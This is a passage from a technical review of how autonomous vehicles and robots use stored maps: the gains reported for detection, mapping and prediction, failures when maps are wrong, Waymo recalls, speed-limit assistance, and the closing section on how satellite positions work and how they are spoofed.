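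They also tried filtering the finished detections by road area, removing anything that was not on a road. This lowered average precision by 1.14 points, because an error in the road area can remove a real car, and the detector cannot recover it. A species list that omits the right animal causes the same problem. When the detector receives the road area as an input instead, the map can make a detection more or less likely without ruling it out.

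In *MapFusion*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) added a map to three existing lidar detectors. They drew the drivable area, pavements and car parks as three images, processed them with a small network, and joined the result to the lidar features cell by cell. They tested the detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, and measured mean average precision (mAP), which averages the detection score over ten kinds of object.

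| Detector | mAP without map | mAP with map |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| SECOND | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| CenterPoint | 59.4% | 60.6% |

The weakest detector gained most. Its score rose by more than 7 points for traffic cones and barriers, but fell by 4 points for trucks. Fang and colleagues also trained the detectors to predict the map from the lidar data as an additional task. On its own, this task raised mAP by 0.4 points on average. The finished detector needs neither the task nor a map while driving, so vehicles without a map can still get a small part of its benefit.

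Cameras should benefit from maps in a different way, because a single image does not directly show how far away things are. Chang, Moon and colleagues, in *BEVMap*, use the map to supply some of the missing distances:

1. The program draws the map around the vehicle, with a colour for each kind of element, and records how far each point is from the vehicle.
2. It projects these points into the images from the six cameras, using the known position and optics of each camera. Pixels that show the road now also carry a distance.
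3. A network estimates the depth of every part of the picture from the camera image and the projected map together.
4. The system uses these depths to place what the cameras show on a grid seen from above. It then adjusts each cell according to whether the map shows road there.

The main measure was the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The map raised the score from 0.377 to 0.395 for the detector BEVDet, and from 0.396 to 0.408 for a stronger one, BEVDepth. BEVDepth scored 0.406 when trained with lidar depth measurements, slightly less than with the map, so the map helped it about as much as using an expensive sensor in training.

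It is less clear whether better depth explains the gain. BEVDet's average position error fell from 73 to 70 centimetres, but BEVDepth's stayed at 67. BEVDepth improved mainly in estimating objects' speed and orientation, perhaps because vehicles usually point along the road. In a separate test of outlining vehicles on the grid, the map helped only beyond 25 metres.

The largest gains that Chang and colleagues report are weak evidence of better perception, because the map in the input already contains the areas being scored, and the model could score well by copying them. The score for outlining car parks rose from 39.1% to 72.4%, and the score for the drivable area rose from 75.4% to 88.8%. The projection also places every map point at the same height below the cameras, so on a hill the projected road should land on the wrong pixels. Stored ground heights like HDNET's could prevent this error.

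### Building a new map with the help of an old one

In online map construction, a vehicle uses its own sensors to predict the lanes, road edges and crossings around it as it drives. The resulting map is up to date, but parked trucks hide parts of the road and distant lanes cover only a few pixels. An older map can fill these gaps. *PriorDrive*, by Zeng, Chang and colleagues, combines three kinds: an SD map from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit; an outdated HD map; and maps that vehicles predicted on earlier drives.

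The difficulty is that these maps contain different kinds of lines, with different numbers of points, and do not line up exactly. PriorDrive converts them all into one format. Every point becomes five values, *[x, y, vₓ, v_y, c]*, which give its position, the direction of the line there, and the type of element, such as a lane divider. A line is an ordered list of points, and a map is a set of lines. An encoder then processes them much as a language model processes text, with points in place of words and lines in place of sentences:

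1. It expands each point's position and direction into a longer list of numbers, using sines and cosines as the geographic prior for species did.
2. It puts an extra marker at the start of every line. After processing, the marker's values serve as a summary of the whole line, and this summary has the same length however many points the line has.
3. In the first layers, points exchange information only with other points on the same line. In later layers, all the lines from all the maps exchange information, which lets the encoder compare overlapping versions of the same road.
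4. The mapping model receives the result. Many such models start from a set of learned guesses, one for each line they might draw, and PriorDrive combines its descriptions of the old lines with these guesses. The model then corrects them with what the cameras show.

Before this, the training program moves or hides some of the points in the maps and trains the encoder to restore them, which prepares it for errors in old maps. This takes about 12 hours, but a developer has to do it only once and can reuse the encoder with different mapping models.

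| Benchmark | Mapping model | Score without PriorDrive | Score with PriorDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | HDMapNet | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| nuScenes | MapTR | 47.3 | 63.3 |
| nuScenes | MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTRv2 | 64.7 | 72.8 |
| OpenLane-V2 | TopoLogic | 44.1 | 48.5 |

HDMapNet's score measures how much the predicted and true areas overlap. OpenLane-V2 uses a combined score for finding lanes and signs and working out how they connect. The other three rows give mAP, averaged over distance limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. A predicted line counts as correct if its distance from the true one is within the limit.

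These gains are much larger than those in object detection, as expected, because an old map contains much of the lane layout but only hints about where the cars are. The gains also depend on how good the old map is. When Zeng and colleagues removed one source at a time from the MapTRv2 version, its score of 75.8 fell to 72.9 without the SD map, 70.6 without the earlier predictions, and 69.3 without the old HD map.

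Simulated outdated HD maps were the most useful source, but also the least realistic. Zeng and colleagues had no real outdated HD maps, so they moved each element of an HD map by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one metre. A crossing in such a map is slightly out of place but still exists. A real outdated map may show a crossing that the city has since removed, or lack a new lane, so these results probably overstate how much a real one would help.

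The usual division of nuScenes also raises scores, because some streets appear in both the training and the test data. When no street appears in both, MapTR without a stored map scores 20.9 instead of 47.3. PriorDrive scores 42.5 on this harder test and the next-best method scores 40.3, a much smaller lead than PriorDrive's gains on familiar streets suggest.

### Predicting where other road users will go

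A self-driving car also has to predict what others will do in the next few seconds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that another car is approaching a junction at 10 metres per second and its tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. After three seconds it could be up to ½ × 3 × 3² = 13.5 metres to either side of its straight path, so without a map the predictor would have to cover a band 27 metres wide. If the map shows that the car's lane leads only straight on or to the right, its likely paths fall within two strips, each about 3.5 metres wide. The predictor then has to estimate which one the driver will choose and how fast the car will go.

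Maps can also identify objects that don't move. Duvallet points out that a mailbox on the map, unlike a pedestrian, is unlikely to move into the road.

Drivers don't always follow the lanes. In a video from San Francisco, a Waymo car meets a vehicle coming the wrong way down a one-way street. The map shows that the other driver is breaking a rule, so the car can slow down and change its path early. A predictor that considered only legal movements would fail to anticipate this path, even if the sensors detected the vehicle clearly.

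If the predictor gives illegal movements a prior probability of 2%, and the sensor data are 100 times as likely under wrong-way driving as under legal driving, Bayes' rule raises the probability of wrong-way driving to 67%. If the prior probability is zero, it stays at zero regardless of the sensor data.

### Matching a route to the lanes

A navigation route is a list of roads, but a car has to follow lanes. An HD map already stores which lanes belong to each road. With only an SD map, the car has to match the lanes it sees to the roads on the route, a task Wan and colleagues call online navigation refinement.

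The task is to assign every lane to exactly one road, while a road may have many lanes. Position alone isn't enough, because satellite positions drift and an SD map may draw a road of six lanes as a single line several metres away from some of them. The predicted lanes can also be broken or missing. Wan and colleagues trained a network that works in five steps:

1. The program cuts all roads, lanes and road edges into short pieces and describes each piece by its two end points and its direction.
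2. It arranges the pieces along connected paths, so that the network compares each one with those before and after it.
3. It rearranges them by position, which places parallel lanes next to each other even if they do not connect. In both arrangements, the network compares pieces only within small groups. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of pieces and not with its square.
4. For each piece of lane, the network gives every nearby road a probability.
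5. A search chooses the most likely sequence of roads in which each road actually connects to the next. A lane therefore cannot jump to an unconnected road that happens to run beside it.

To train and test the network, annotators matched lanes to roads by hand in more than 30,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. Wrong and missed matches both lower the score, which ranges from 0 to 100. The table compares the network with EAM³, the best earlier method in the test.

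| | Accurate lane map | Lanes predicted by MapTRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAM³ | 72.9 (345 ms) | 39.1 (679 ms) |
| New network, small version | 78.2 (34 ms) | 44.8 (35 ms) |
| New network, large version | 78.7 (70 ms) | 45.0 (74 ms) |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about half a metre in 34 milliseconds and nearly five metres in 345. Wan and colleagues measured these times on an Nvidia A6000, a powerful workstation graphics card, with a server processor. A car's computer, which also runs other tasks at the same time, could well be slower.

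With predicted lanes, the score drops by more than 30 points. Matching errors don't explain the whole drop, because the score also counts a path as wrong if it lies more than a metre from the true one, even if the network assigns it to the right road. The small version scored higher, at 54.8, with better lane predictions from SeqGrowGraph, a different mapping model, but that is still low for a system that tells a car which lane to take.

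Arranging the pieces along connected paths helped much more than arranging them by position. In tests of the large version, position alone scored 62.1, connected paths alone scored 74.1, and both together scored 77.8. The matching rules also seem to carry over between cities, since a network trained only on Boston scored 77.3 in Singapore, compared with 77.5 for one trained there.

### Detailed maps at Waymo, sparse maps at Kodiak

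Companies disagree about how much of this information to store in advance. Waymo argues for a detailed map because it lets the car concentrate on what changes, such as vehicles and pedestrians, as a driver can on a familiar road. If the sensors detect a road closure that isn't on the map, the car finds another route. Most map updates are automatic, but the mapping team checks some of them before the fleet receives them.

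Kodiak, which makes driving systems for trucks, stores only the few map details that its trucks need. Duvallet accepts that HD maps work "pretty well for robotaxis" but gives two reasons why they suit highways less. The first is that highways have few buildings or kerbs that a vehicle could use to locate itself on a detailed map. The second is that a long-haul truck often has only one highway to its destination, whereas a taxi can avoid a street until the company updates the map. A small map also has fewer entries that can go out of date, and Kodiak can correct it with data from its ordinary trucks.

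When the map and sensors disagree, Kodiak's trucks follow the sensors and build a temporary map as they drive. The company calls this rule "perception over priors". The rule should also limit the damage from a falsified map, but only where the sensors can detect the road, because nothing on the truck can detect a false entry about a junction two kilometres ahead.

Lighter maps leave more work to the truck. NVIDIA's *Quick on Their Fleet* explains that Kodiak's light maps require the vehicle to detect every sign and road object as it drives, which takes a powerful computer. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it recommends its own Drive Orin chip, which performs more than 250 trillion operations per second. But HDNET's timings support the general point, since predicting a map added 30 milliseconds compared with reading a stored one. Kodiak's system completes its full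 cycle, from sensing to steering, ten times a second. If its steps ran one after another, a 30-millisecond delay would take up almost a third of each cycle.

Recent statements from the two companies suggest the difference is narrowing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces HD maps and predictions of what other road users will do. The model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it and runs those on board. The system also keeps an explicit list of objects and road elements, which Waymo uses to check that the system's decisions are safe. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announced driverless service in five more cities, does not mention maps. It describes comparing the system's performance in each city with a proven baseline and refining the AI where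 necessary.

That silence is weak evidence that Waymo needs its maps less. Waymo still says on its website that it maps each new area in "incredible detail" before its cars begin operating there. A model that can produce an HD map could make stored maps cheaper to build and update without replacing them.

In its annual report for 2025, Kodiak AI (2026) still lists independence from HD maps among its main advantages, although its trucks use "limited pre-existing information". The company now makes the same argument for oil fields and military terrain, where detailed maps are hard to build or maintain.

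Neither company's record shows which approach is better or how much the maps contributed, because the two use different vehicles on different roads. By December 2025 Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, and by its own count its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Kodiak had completed more than 10,700 hours of paid driverless operation, but its driverless service was still confined to industrial sites and their roads. It planned to begin driverless long-haul trips by the end of 2026, so its record did not yet cover the highways for which Duvallet recommends sparse maps.

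## What happens when the stored map is wrong

Most of the gains from stored maps come from tests in which the map was right or nearly right, and training mostly uses such maps too. Training reduces a network's average error, and if the map already contains most of the answer, copying it produces fewer errors than working out the lanes from blurred and partly blocked camera images. Training therefore rewards copying, and the network gets little practice with roads that differ from the map.

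### Models that copy the map

Bateman, Xu and colleagues describe this effect at Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*. They trained a network to predict lanes, road edges and driveways from cameras, lidar and a stored HD map. When the stored map was always right in training, the network became what they call a "pass-through" model, which reproduces the map and ignores the sensors.

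This model still scored an mAP of 82.4 out of 100 when it was given Nuro's map from 2020 and tested on 1,240 scenes from the second half of 2023, all in places where the road had changed. It scored this high because most of the lines in each scene were the same as before. A model can therefore score well on changed roads without observing them.

Removing the map shows how much a network can depend on it. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based network that can use both an HD map and its own earlier predictions for the same stretch of road. A version that always had a map in training scored 82.9 with a map and 16.6 without one. The same network with different training scored 74.0 without a map, so the cameras did not cause the drop.

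That training covers three situations, or modes. In half of the training samples the network gets no stored information, in 30% it gets its earlier predictions, and in 20% it gets those predictions and an HD map. The training program also moves about half of the map's lines by up to six metres. Peng and colleagues compared this with simpler mixtures:

| Situations in training | mAP without a map | mAP with a map |
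|---|---|---|
| Always a map | 16.6 | 82.9 |
| No stored information, or a map | 60.6 | 77.4 |
| Earlier predictions, with or without a map | 69.0 | 84.4 |
| All three modes | 74.0 | 80.9 |

Compared with always having a map, the three modes do two points worse when a map is available and 57 points better when it is not. The third mixture does 3.5 points better than the three modes with a map and 5 points worse without one, so the choice between them depends on how often the vehicle drives where it has no map.

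A network's score can drop sharply when the map is removed even if the network has learned from its cameras. In *D2HDMap*, Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested Peng and colleagues' network on streets that did not appear in the training data. It scored 80.7 with an accurate HD map and 38.4 without it. The best network they compared that had no stored map scored 35.6, so most of the 42-point drop came from losing the answers in the map. To tell whether a network has failed to learn from its cameras, a tester needs to compare its score without the map to that of a network that never had one.

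D2HDMap gives the network less to copy because it stores only drivelines, the paths that vehicles follow along their lanes. The network has to find the painted lines and road edges with its cameras. The network scored 44.8 with the drivelines and 37.8 without them. It is much less accurate than a network given a correct HD map, but its score also drops much less when the map is missing.

### When lines are missing

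A map with gaps can be worse than no map. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network that predicts lane dividers, road edges and crossings from cameras and an SD map. The network uses diffusion, which starts with random lines and corrects them over several steps. Each step uses the SD map and then the camera data. The researchers expected this process to remove outdated roads much as it removes random noise.

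A correct map raised the network's score for an area of 100 by 50 metres from 22.4 to 27.2. In a version of the test with areas of different sizes, the map made no difference at 60 by 30 metres but raised the score from 6.1 to 9.6 at 150 by 75 metres. As with HDNET, the map helps most at long range, where the cameras are also least able to correct errors in it.

Monninger and colleagues then removed lines from the map at random. With more than about 70% of them missing, the network scored below the baseline for working without a map, probably because it had learned to treat empty space on a map as evidence that no road is there. That inference is sound for a complete map, but when the map has gaps it can lead the network to miss real roads. A system can avoid this mistake if it detects that it has no map, but it may not detect that a map is incomplete.

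In another example, from a night scene, the network left out a side road that was missing from the SD map. This is weaker evidence, because the road was barely visible and a similar network without a map missed it too.

The usual remedy is to remove lines at random during training, so that the network learns that a blank area may contain a road. Dropping 10% of the lines worked best overall in NavMapFusion. It made the network more robust to gaps and kept its score competitive when the map was complete. Dropping 30% gave steadier results on maps with many gaps, but lower scores on complete maps than dropping 20%.

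Bateman and colleagues found that dropping a large share of map lines during training can seriously harm performance. They trained their network with several kinds of small map errors and varied only the share of dropped lines. On the real road changes, it scored 85.7 with 10% of lines dropped, 84.4 with 40%, 83.1 with 60% and 60.7 with 80%. The last score is below the 69.5 of a network trained without maps and given one only in the test. Contrary to their expectation, making the map less reliable did not gradually shift the network towards its sensors.

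Developers can also have a reason to make a network rely more on the map. The final version of NavMapFusion does this by blanking out the camera data in 30% of training cases, which raised its score with a correct map from 26.6 to 27.2. A team that tested only with correct maps would count this as an improvement, even if it made the network more vulnerable to wrong ones.

### A correct map in the wrong place

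If a vehicle is wrong about its position, it can load an accurate map of the wrong place. Monninger and colleagues simulated two such errors. In one, the network received the SD map around a random point, which might not be near a road. In the other, it received the map from another moment in the driving data, so the map always showed a plausible street. They then repeated the training with the same kind of error in 10% of cases.

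| Training | Correct map | Random point | Another street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct maps only | 26.6 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 10% from random points | 25.9 | 24.4 | not reported |
| 10% from other streets | 24.7 | not reported | 24.0 |

The score without a map was 22.4, so the ordinary network did worse with either error than with no map. The plausible street did more damage, probably because nothing in the map showed that it was out of place.

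Training with maps of other streets almost removed the damage from a wrong map, but it also removed most of the benefit of a correct one. After this training, the network scored only 0.7 points higher with a correct map than with a map of a different street, which suggests that it had largely stopped using the map. Even with a wrong map, it still scored 1.6 points higher than the network without a map. A map of another street contains no information about the road ahead, so the extra training must have helped in some other way, perhaps by improving how the network uses its cameras.

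The training lowers the score by 1.9 points when the map is right and raises it by 6.2 when the map is wrong. It therefore raises the average score only if the map is wrong in more than 1.9 / (1.9 + 6.2), or about 23%, of cases. Ordinary position errors should be much rarer than that, so the reasons to use such training are the damage that a rare error can do and the chance that somebody causes the error deliberately.

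Smaller position errors are more common and also matter. Shon and colleagues shifted and rotated the vehicle's estimated pose by random amounts. The error sizes in the table are standard deviations, so about a third of the individual errors were larger.

| Error in the pose | Trained with correct poses | Trained with pose errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | not applicable |
| 0.5 m | 39.1 | 38.8 |
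| 1 m | 32.2 | 36.0 |
| 5° | 31.2 | 34.7 |
| 2 m and 5° | 25.4 | 32.3 |

With an error of five degrees, a point 30 metres ahead moves 2.6 metres to the side, which is most of a lane's width. Training with errors recovered about a third of the loss in the hardest case, but the network still scored only 32.3, compared with 37.8 without drivelines. The wrong pose also misplaces the network's own earlier predictions, which accounts for part of this shortfall. Still, a vehicle that detects this much uncertainty in its position would probably do better without the map.

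The table doesn't show whether training with large errors lowers the network's score when the pose is correct, because Shon and colleagues seem to have trained the network separately for each size of error.

A satellite photograph can serve as a stored map too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSMap*, combine camera images with an overhead picture that the vehicle has saved in advance. One part of the network predicts the road layout from the cameras and another predicts it from the picture. For each small cell of the area, the system then weights the two by how confident each prediction is:

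*combined features = (c × camera features + s × satellite features) / (c + s)*

Here *c* and *s* are the two confidence values. If the cameras fail, *c* falls and the model relies more on the satellite picture. With all six cameras blacked out, the simpler version of ReSMap still scored 40.1, down from 47.3, while a well-known network that uses only cameras fell from 40.3 to 0.1. Stored context is thus a valuable backup, and discarding it whenever it conflicts with the sensors would lose some of that value.

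The weighting gives less protection when the picture is wrong. A sharp picture of the wrong spot can still produce a confident prediction, so *s* may not fall. Kim and colleagues shifted or rotated the picture in 20% of samples, with standard deviations of one metre and five degrees, and the full version's score fell from 54.9 to 51.9. When they instead used the picture from the previous or next moment, as if the position had arrived late, the score fell to 51.6.

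These losses look small partly because the other 80% of the pictures were correct. If the loss grew in proportion, shifting every picture would lower mAP by about 15 points and erase the network's entire advantage over the camera-only one. This is a rough estimate because mAP is not a simple average over samples.

Uni-PrevPredMap handled large errors better. It scored 85.6 with a perfect map and 74.0 with an empty one. It scored 80.3 when Peng and colleagues moved individual lines by up to nine metres, and 74.6 when they shifted the whole map by up to the same distance. Individually displaced lines may be easier to detect because they no longer fit their neighbours, while a shifted map stays internally consistent. The network was also trained on maps with individually displaced lines but not on shifted maps.

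Even the shifted map gave slightly better results than no map, unlike in NavMapFusion and D2HDMap. However, Peng and colleagues used the usual nuScenes split, so the network may have recognised some of the errors because it had seen the same streets in training.

### Damaged maps for indoor robots

A robot that plans its whole route from a map has no camera image to correct the map while planning. In *NavOne*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network that receives a written instruction, such as to walk past the kitchen and stop in the bedroom, along with three overhead maps of the building. The maps show colours, free floor space, and labelled objects and surfaces, respectively. The network marks the likely route and destination in a single pass, and a standard search program then finds a path that avoids obstacles.

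Zhan and colleagues damaged all three maps at once. They gave random pixels the wrong object label, swapped free and blocked floor cells, and added noise to the colours. A simulated attempt counted as successful if the robot stopped within three metres of its goal.

| Damage | Trained on clean maps | Trained with 10% damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| 10% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 36.8% | 44.2% |
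| 30% | 29.7% | 42.0% |

The added training did not measurably reduce performance on clean maps. Performance there rose slightly, but this could be chance because the test had only 1,003 routes. Unlike the road networks, this network could not learn to rely on a camera instead. It probably learned to use neighbouring pixels, since a bed is still recognisable when a few labels in the middle of it are wrong. That skill would not help with a locked door or a moved wall, where all the pixels have the same wrong label.

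### Simulated errors and real road changes

Nearly all of these tests use invented errors, because real changes are rare and researchers seldom have the old map, the new map and sensor data for the same place. Peng and colleagues point out that no public benchmark provides all three. Bateman and colleagues used Nuro's own maps from several years to check whether success on invented errors predicts success on real ones.

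| Training | mAP with invented errors | mAP with real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Map always right | 89.8 | 82.4 |
| Small errors of several kinds | 99.3 | 85.7 |
| The same, with larger position errors | 99.4 | 86.5 |

The network trained with small map errors nearly solved the test with invented changes. On real changes, it scored only 3.3 points higher than the network that copied the map, and the best setting gained 4.1 points. Most lines in each scene were unchanged, so the networks must have done considerably worse on the lines that had changed.

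The network could correct small differences in the shape of a kerb or driveway, but it mostly reverted to the old map where the city had added a traffic island or built a new road. Moving and deleting lines at random doesn't reproduce such changes, because they make many lines appear, disappear and connect differently at once. The invented errors in the test were also small and of the same kinds as those in training, which made a high score easier to reach.

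This finding weakens the other results as evidence for safety on real roads. Networks trained with missing or misplaced lines clearly learn to handle them, but tests on streets with new layouts are needed to show whether the training also helps there.

### Two Waymo recalls

A wrong map entry often has no effect until something else fails as well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, concerns a driverless car that hit a wooden utility pole on May 21, 2024. The car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. According to the filing, such a collision could occur only if four conditions held together:

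- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Either a correct map entry or a higher damage score would have prevented the collision. Waymo raised the score in a software update and added the missing road edges near poles to the map. By June 6, all 672 affected cars were using the new versions.

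In this arrangement, one safeguard can hide a weakness in another. As long as the map keeps cars away from poles, a low damage score causes no accidents, so the company has little reason to investigate. The filing does not state whether that happened here. A company can test for such weaknesses in simulation by deleting correct map entries and checking whether the car still avoids the objects they marked.

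Another recall involved roads that had changed temporarily, but the company did not blame its map. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones that had been planned in advance. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

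According to the filing, the defect may have occurred because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. The filing does not mention a map error. A stored map may still have contributed, since a map that shows an open lane becomes wrong when workers close it, but that is an inference. The filing does show that following the sensors over the map protects a car only if the software recognises what the sensors detect and gives it enough weight.

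After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve its response to freeway closures. It imposed restrictions again after the May events, decided on June 8 to issue a recall and began installing new software on June 16. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

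### Speed-limit assistance

Millions of drivers meet a simpler form of the same conflict between map and camera in intelligent speed assistance. This system shows the current speed limit and warns the driver, or reduces the engine's power, when the car exceeds it. The driver stays in control. The EU has required it in new vehicle types since July 2022 and in all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical rules.

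The car can get the limit from a camera that reads signs, from a stored map, or from both. van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025), in *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*, a guideline from an industry association, call the two sources complementary and distinguish three kinds of limit:

- An explicit limit appears as a number on a sign, including electronic signs and temporary signs at roadworks.
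- An implicit limit follows from a sign that does not state a number for the new limit, such as one that ends an earlier restriction.
- A conditional limit applies only at certain times or in certain weather or traffic.

A camera can read a temporary speed limit sign that no map contains, while a map can supply the limit when a lorry hides the sign or when the car joins a road between two signs. A map can also supply the number when a sign implies a limit without stating it, because that limit depends on the country and type of road, which the map records.

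A draft of the EU rules, published with comments by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), states that signs on the road should always take precedence over other information, so a sign should override the map when the two disagree. A simple system would use the map's limit until the camera reads a different one. It would then have to decide how long the sign remains valid. It could return to the map's limit too early, or it could keep a temporary limit after the car leaves a construction zone because the camera missed the sign that ends it.

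Giving the camera precedence protects against an old map but not against a misread sign. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that testers in the UK saw cars display limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which are legal limits there. A system could reject such readings by checking them against a list of the country's limits. Checking against the stored limit for the road would be stricter, but it would sometimes reject a genuine temporary sign.

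To gain approval, a system must show the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test of about 250 miles, and display a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, drove three cars for more than 4,500 miles. It measured accuracy by distance and by the share of limit changes that each car displayed correctly.

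| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | almost 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars passed the 90% mark by distance, but the MG was wrong at about one change in four. Both can be true because most of a journey takes place between changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit changes every two miles, and that a car misses one change in four but corrects itself after 0.7 miles. It would be wrong for only about 9% of the distance and would pass, even though it often fails just when the driver needs the information.

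The size of the error matters too. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but larger ones. If the displayed limit also sets the cruise control speed, a large error can make the car brake or accelerate suddenly.

These results don't show how many of the errors came from maps. The engineer said the Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and that it had trouble with LED signs, which suggests a camera problem. The MG's close relative, the ZS Hybrid, also combines stored limits with camera readings, according to Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. To separate the causes, a tester would have to record the map's limit, the camera's reading and the displayed limit at every change.

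Thatcham wants regulators to measure accuracy where the speed limit changes, and its engineer suggests a minimum of 90%, which only the BMW reached. Euro NCAP has begun to revise its tests. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP will drive each car about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries and record how the car responds to different signs and conditions.

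## How a device works out its position, and how that position is falsified

Most phones, drones and vehicles get their position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS or Europe's Galileo. A geographic prior or a stored map is only as reliable as the position the device uses to look it up, and an attacker can falsify that position in several ways.

### Positions from travel times

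A navigation satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver subtracts the time in the signal from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the ground, so the signal takes around 70 milliseconds to arrive.

The satellites carry atomic clocks, but a phone has a cheap quartz clock, and an error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as another unknown. For each satellite *i*, it has the equation

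*measured distance = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b*

Here *(xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ)* is the satellite's position, *(x, y, z)* is the receiver's position, *c* is the speed of light, and *b* is how far the receiver's clock is ahead. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The solution also corrects the clock, which is why phone networks and power grids use satellite signals to keep time.

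### Why civilian signals are easy to imitate

Satellite navigation signals reach the ground with about a tenth of a quadrillionth of a watt, weaker than the background radio noise. A receiver can pick them out only by matching them against a pattern known in advance. That pattern is public so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone imitate the signals. Most civilian signals carry no authentication (a digital proof of origin), though Galileo has begun to offer it.

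A nearby transmitter can easily overpower such weak signals. C4ADS's *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), an investigation by a nonprofit security research group, reports that false signals from a Russian airbase in Syria would be 500 times as strong as the real ones for aircraft flying near the transmitter. Spoofing equipment once cost tens of thousands of dollars, but by 2019 it cost a few hundred.

Many receivers are also old. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), engineer Todd Humphreys says that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal and no aircraft has a built-in GPS receiver that can use anything newer. Receiving signals from several satellite systems doesn't guarantee protection. JMIC (2025), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, described interference in October 2025 that affected ships'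 equipment using GPS, Galileo and Russia's GLONASS.

A single transmitter can imitate a whole set of satellites. The journey from the transmitter to the receiver adds the same delay to every false signal, which changes the calculated clock error *b* but not the position. So every receiver that locks on to the same false signals calculates roughly the same position, wherever it really is. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, found this pattern off Gaza, where dozens of ships' reported positions jumped to the same small area at an airport in Jordan.

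### Abrupt and gradual false positions

C4ADS distinguishes two kinds of spoofing. In the first, the false position is usually obvious to the user and serves mainly to prevent the use of satellite navigation. In June 2017, for example, the captain of the merchant ship *Atria* saw the ship's position jump to an airport about 20 kilometres away. More than two dozen other vessels in the Black Sea reported similar problems that day.

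In the second kind, the attacker tries to mislead the user without being noticed. The false signal first matches the receiver's true position, so the reported position doesn't jump when the receiver locks on to it. The attacker then slowly moves the false position away. Suppose it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, about the effect of a weak current on a ship. After ten minutes the position is wrong by 300 metres, but no single step looked implausible. Simple software can reject a jump of 20 kilometres in one second, because it implies a speed of 72,000 km/h.

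Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated the gradual method on an $80 million yacht in 2013. As the false position drifted off the planned route, the captain made small corrections that turned the real ship several degrees off course. No alarm sounded. An autopilot or a hovering drone would correct in the same way, moving in the opposite direction to the false drift.

Norwegian researchers have also shown that spoofing can take effect slowly. At Jammertest, an annual exercise on the island of Andøya, engineers and public agencies expose equipment to jamming and spoofing. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which a team raised the strength of a false signal over about 40 minutes. On a map display, the test site's reported position moved into the Norwegian Sea. The article's headline wrongly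 attributes this shift to a helicopter, although a helicopter and a small plane did show false tracks during the exercise.

The team also tracked the difference, in nanoseconds, between a clock exposed to the false signal and one that got its time by fibre-optic cable from outside the test area. A wrong clock can matter even on a stationary device, because it can put the wrong time on a camera frame or a message.

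The distinction between obvious and hidden spoofing applies only when somebody is watching. A captain can see that a position placing the ship at an airport is false, but a device that acts on each new position without checking it can respond to even an absurd jump.

### Wi-Fi positions and invented coordinates

Satellite signals are often too weak to use indoors, so phones also find their position from nearby Wi-Fi networks. Each router regularly broadcasts an identifier. The phone sends the identifiers it receives to a location service, which looks up the routers' locations in a database and uses them to estimate the phone's position, for example by giving more weight to routers with stronger signals. Much of the database comes from other phones that used satellite signals to record their positions as they passed the routers.

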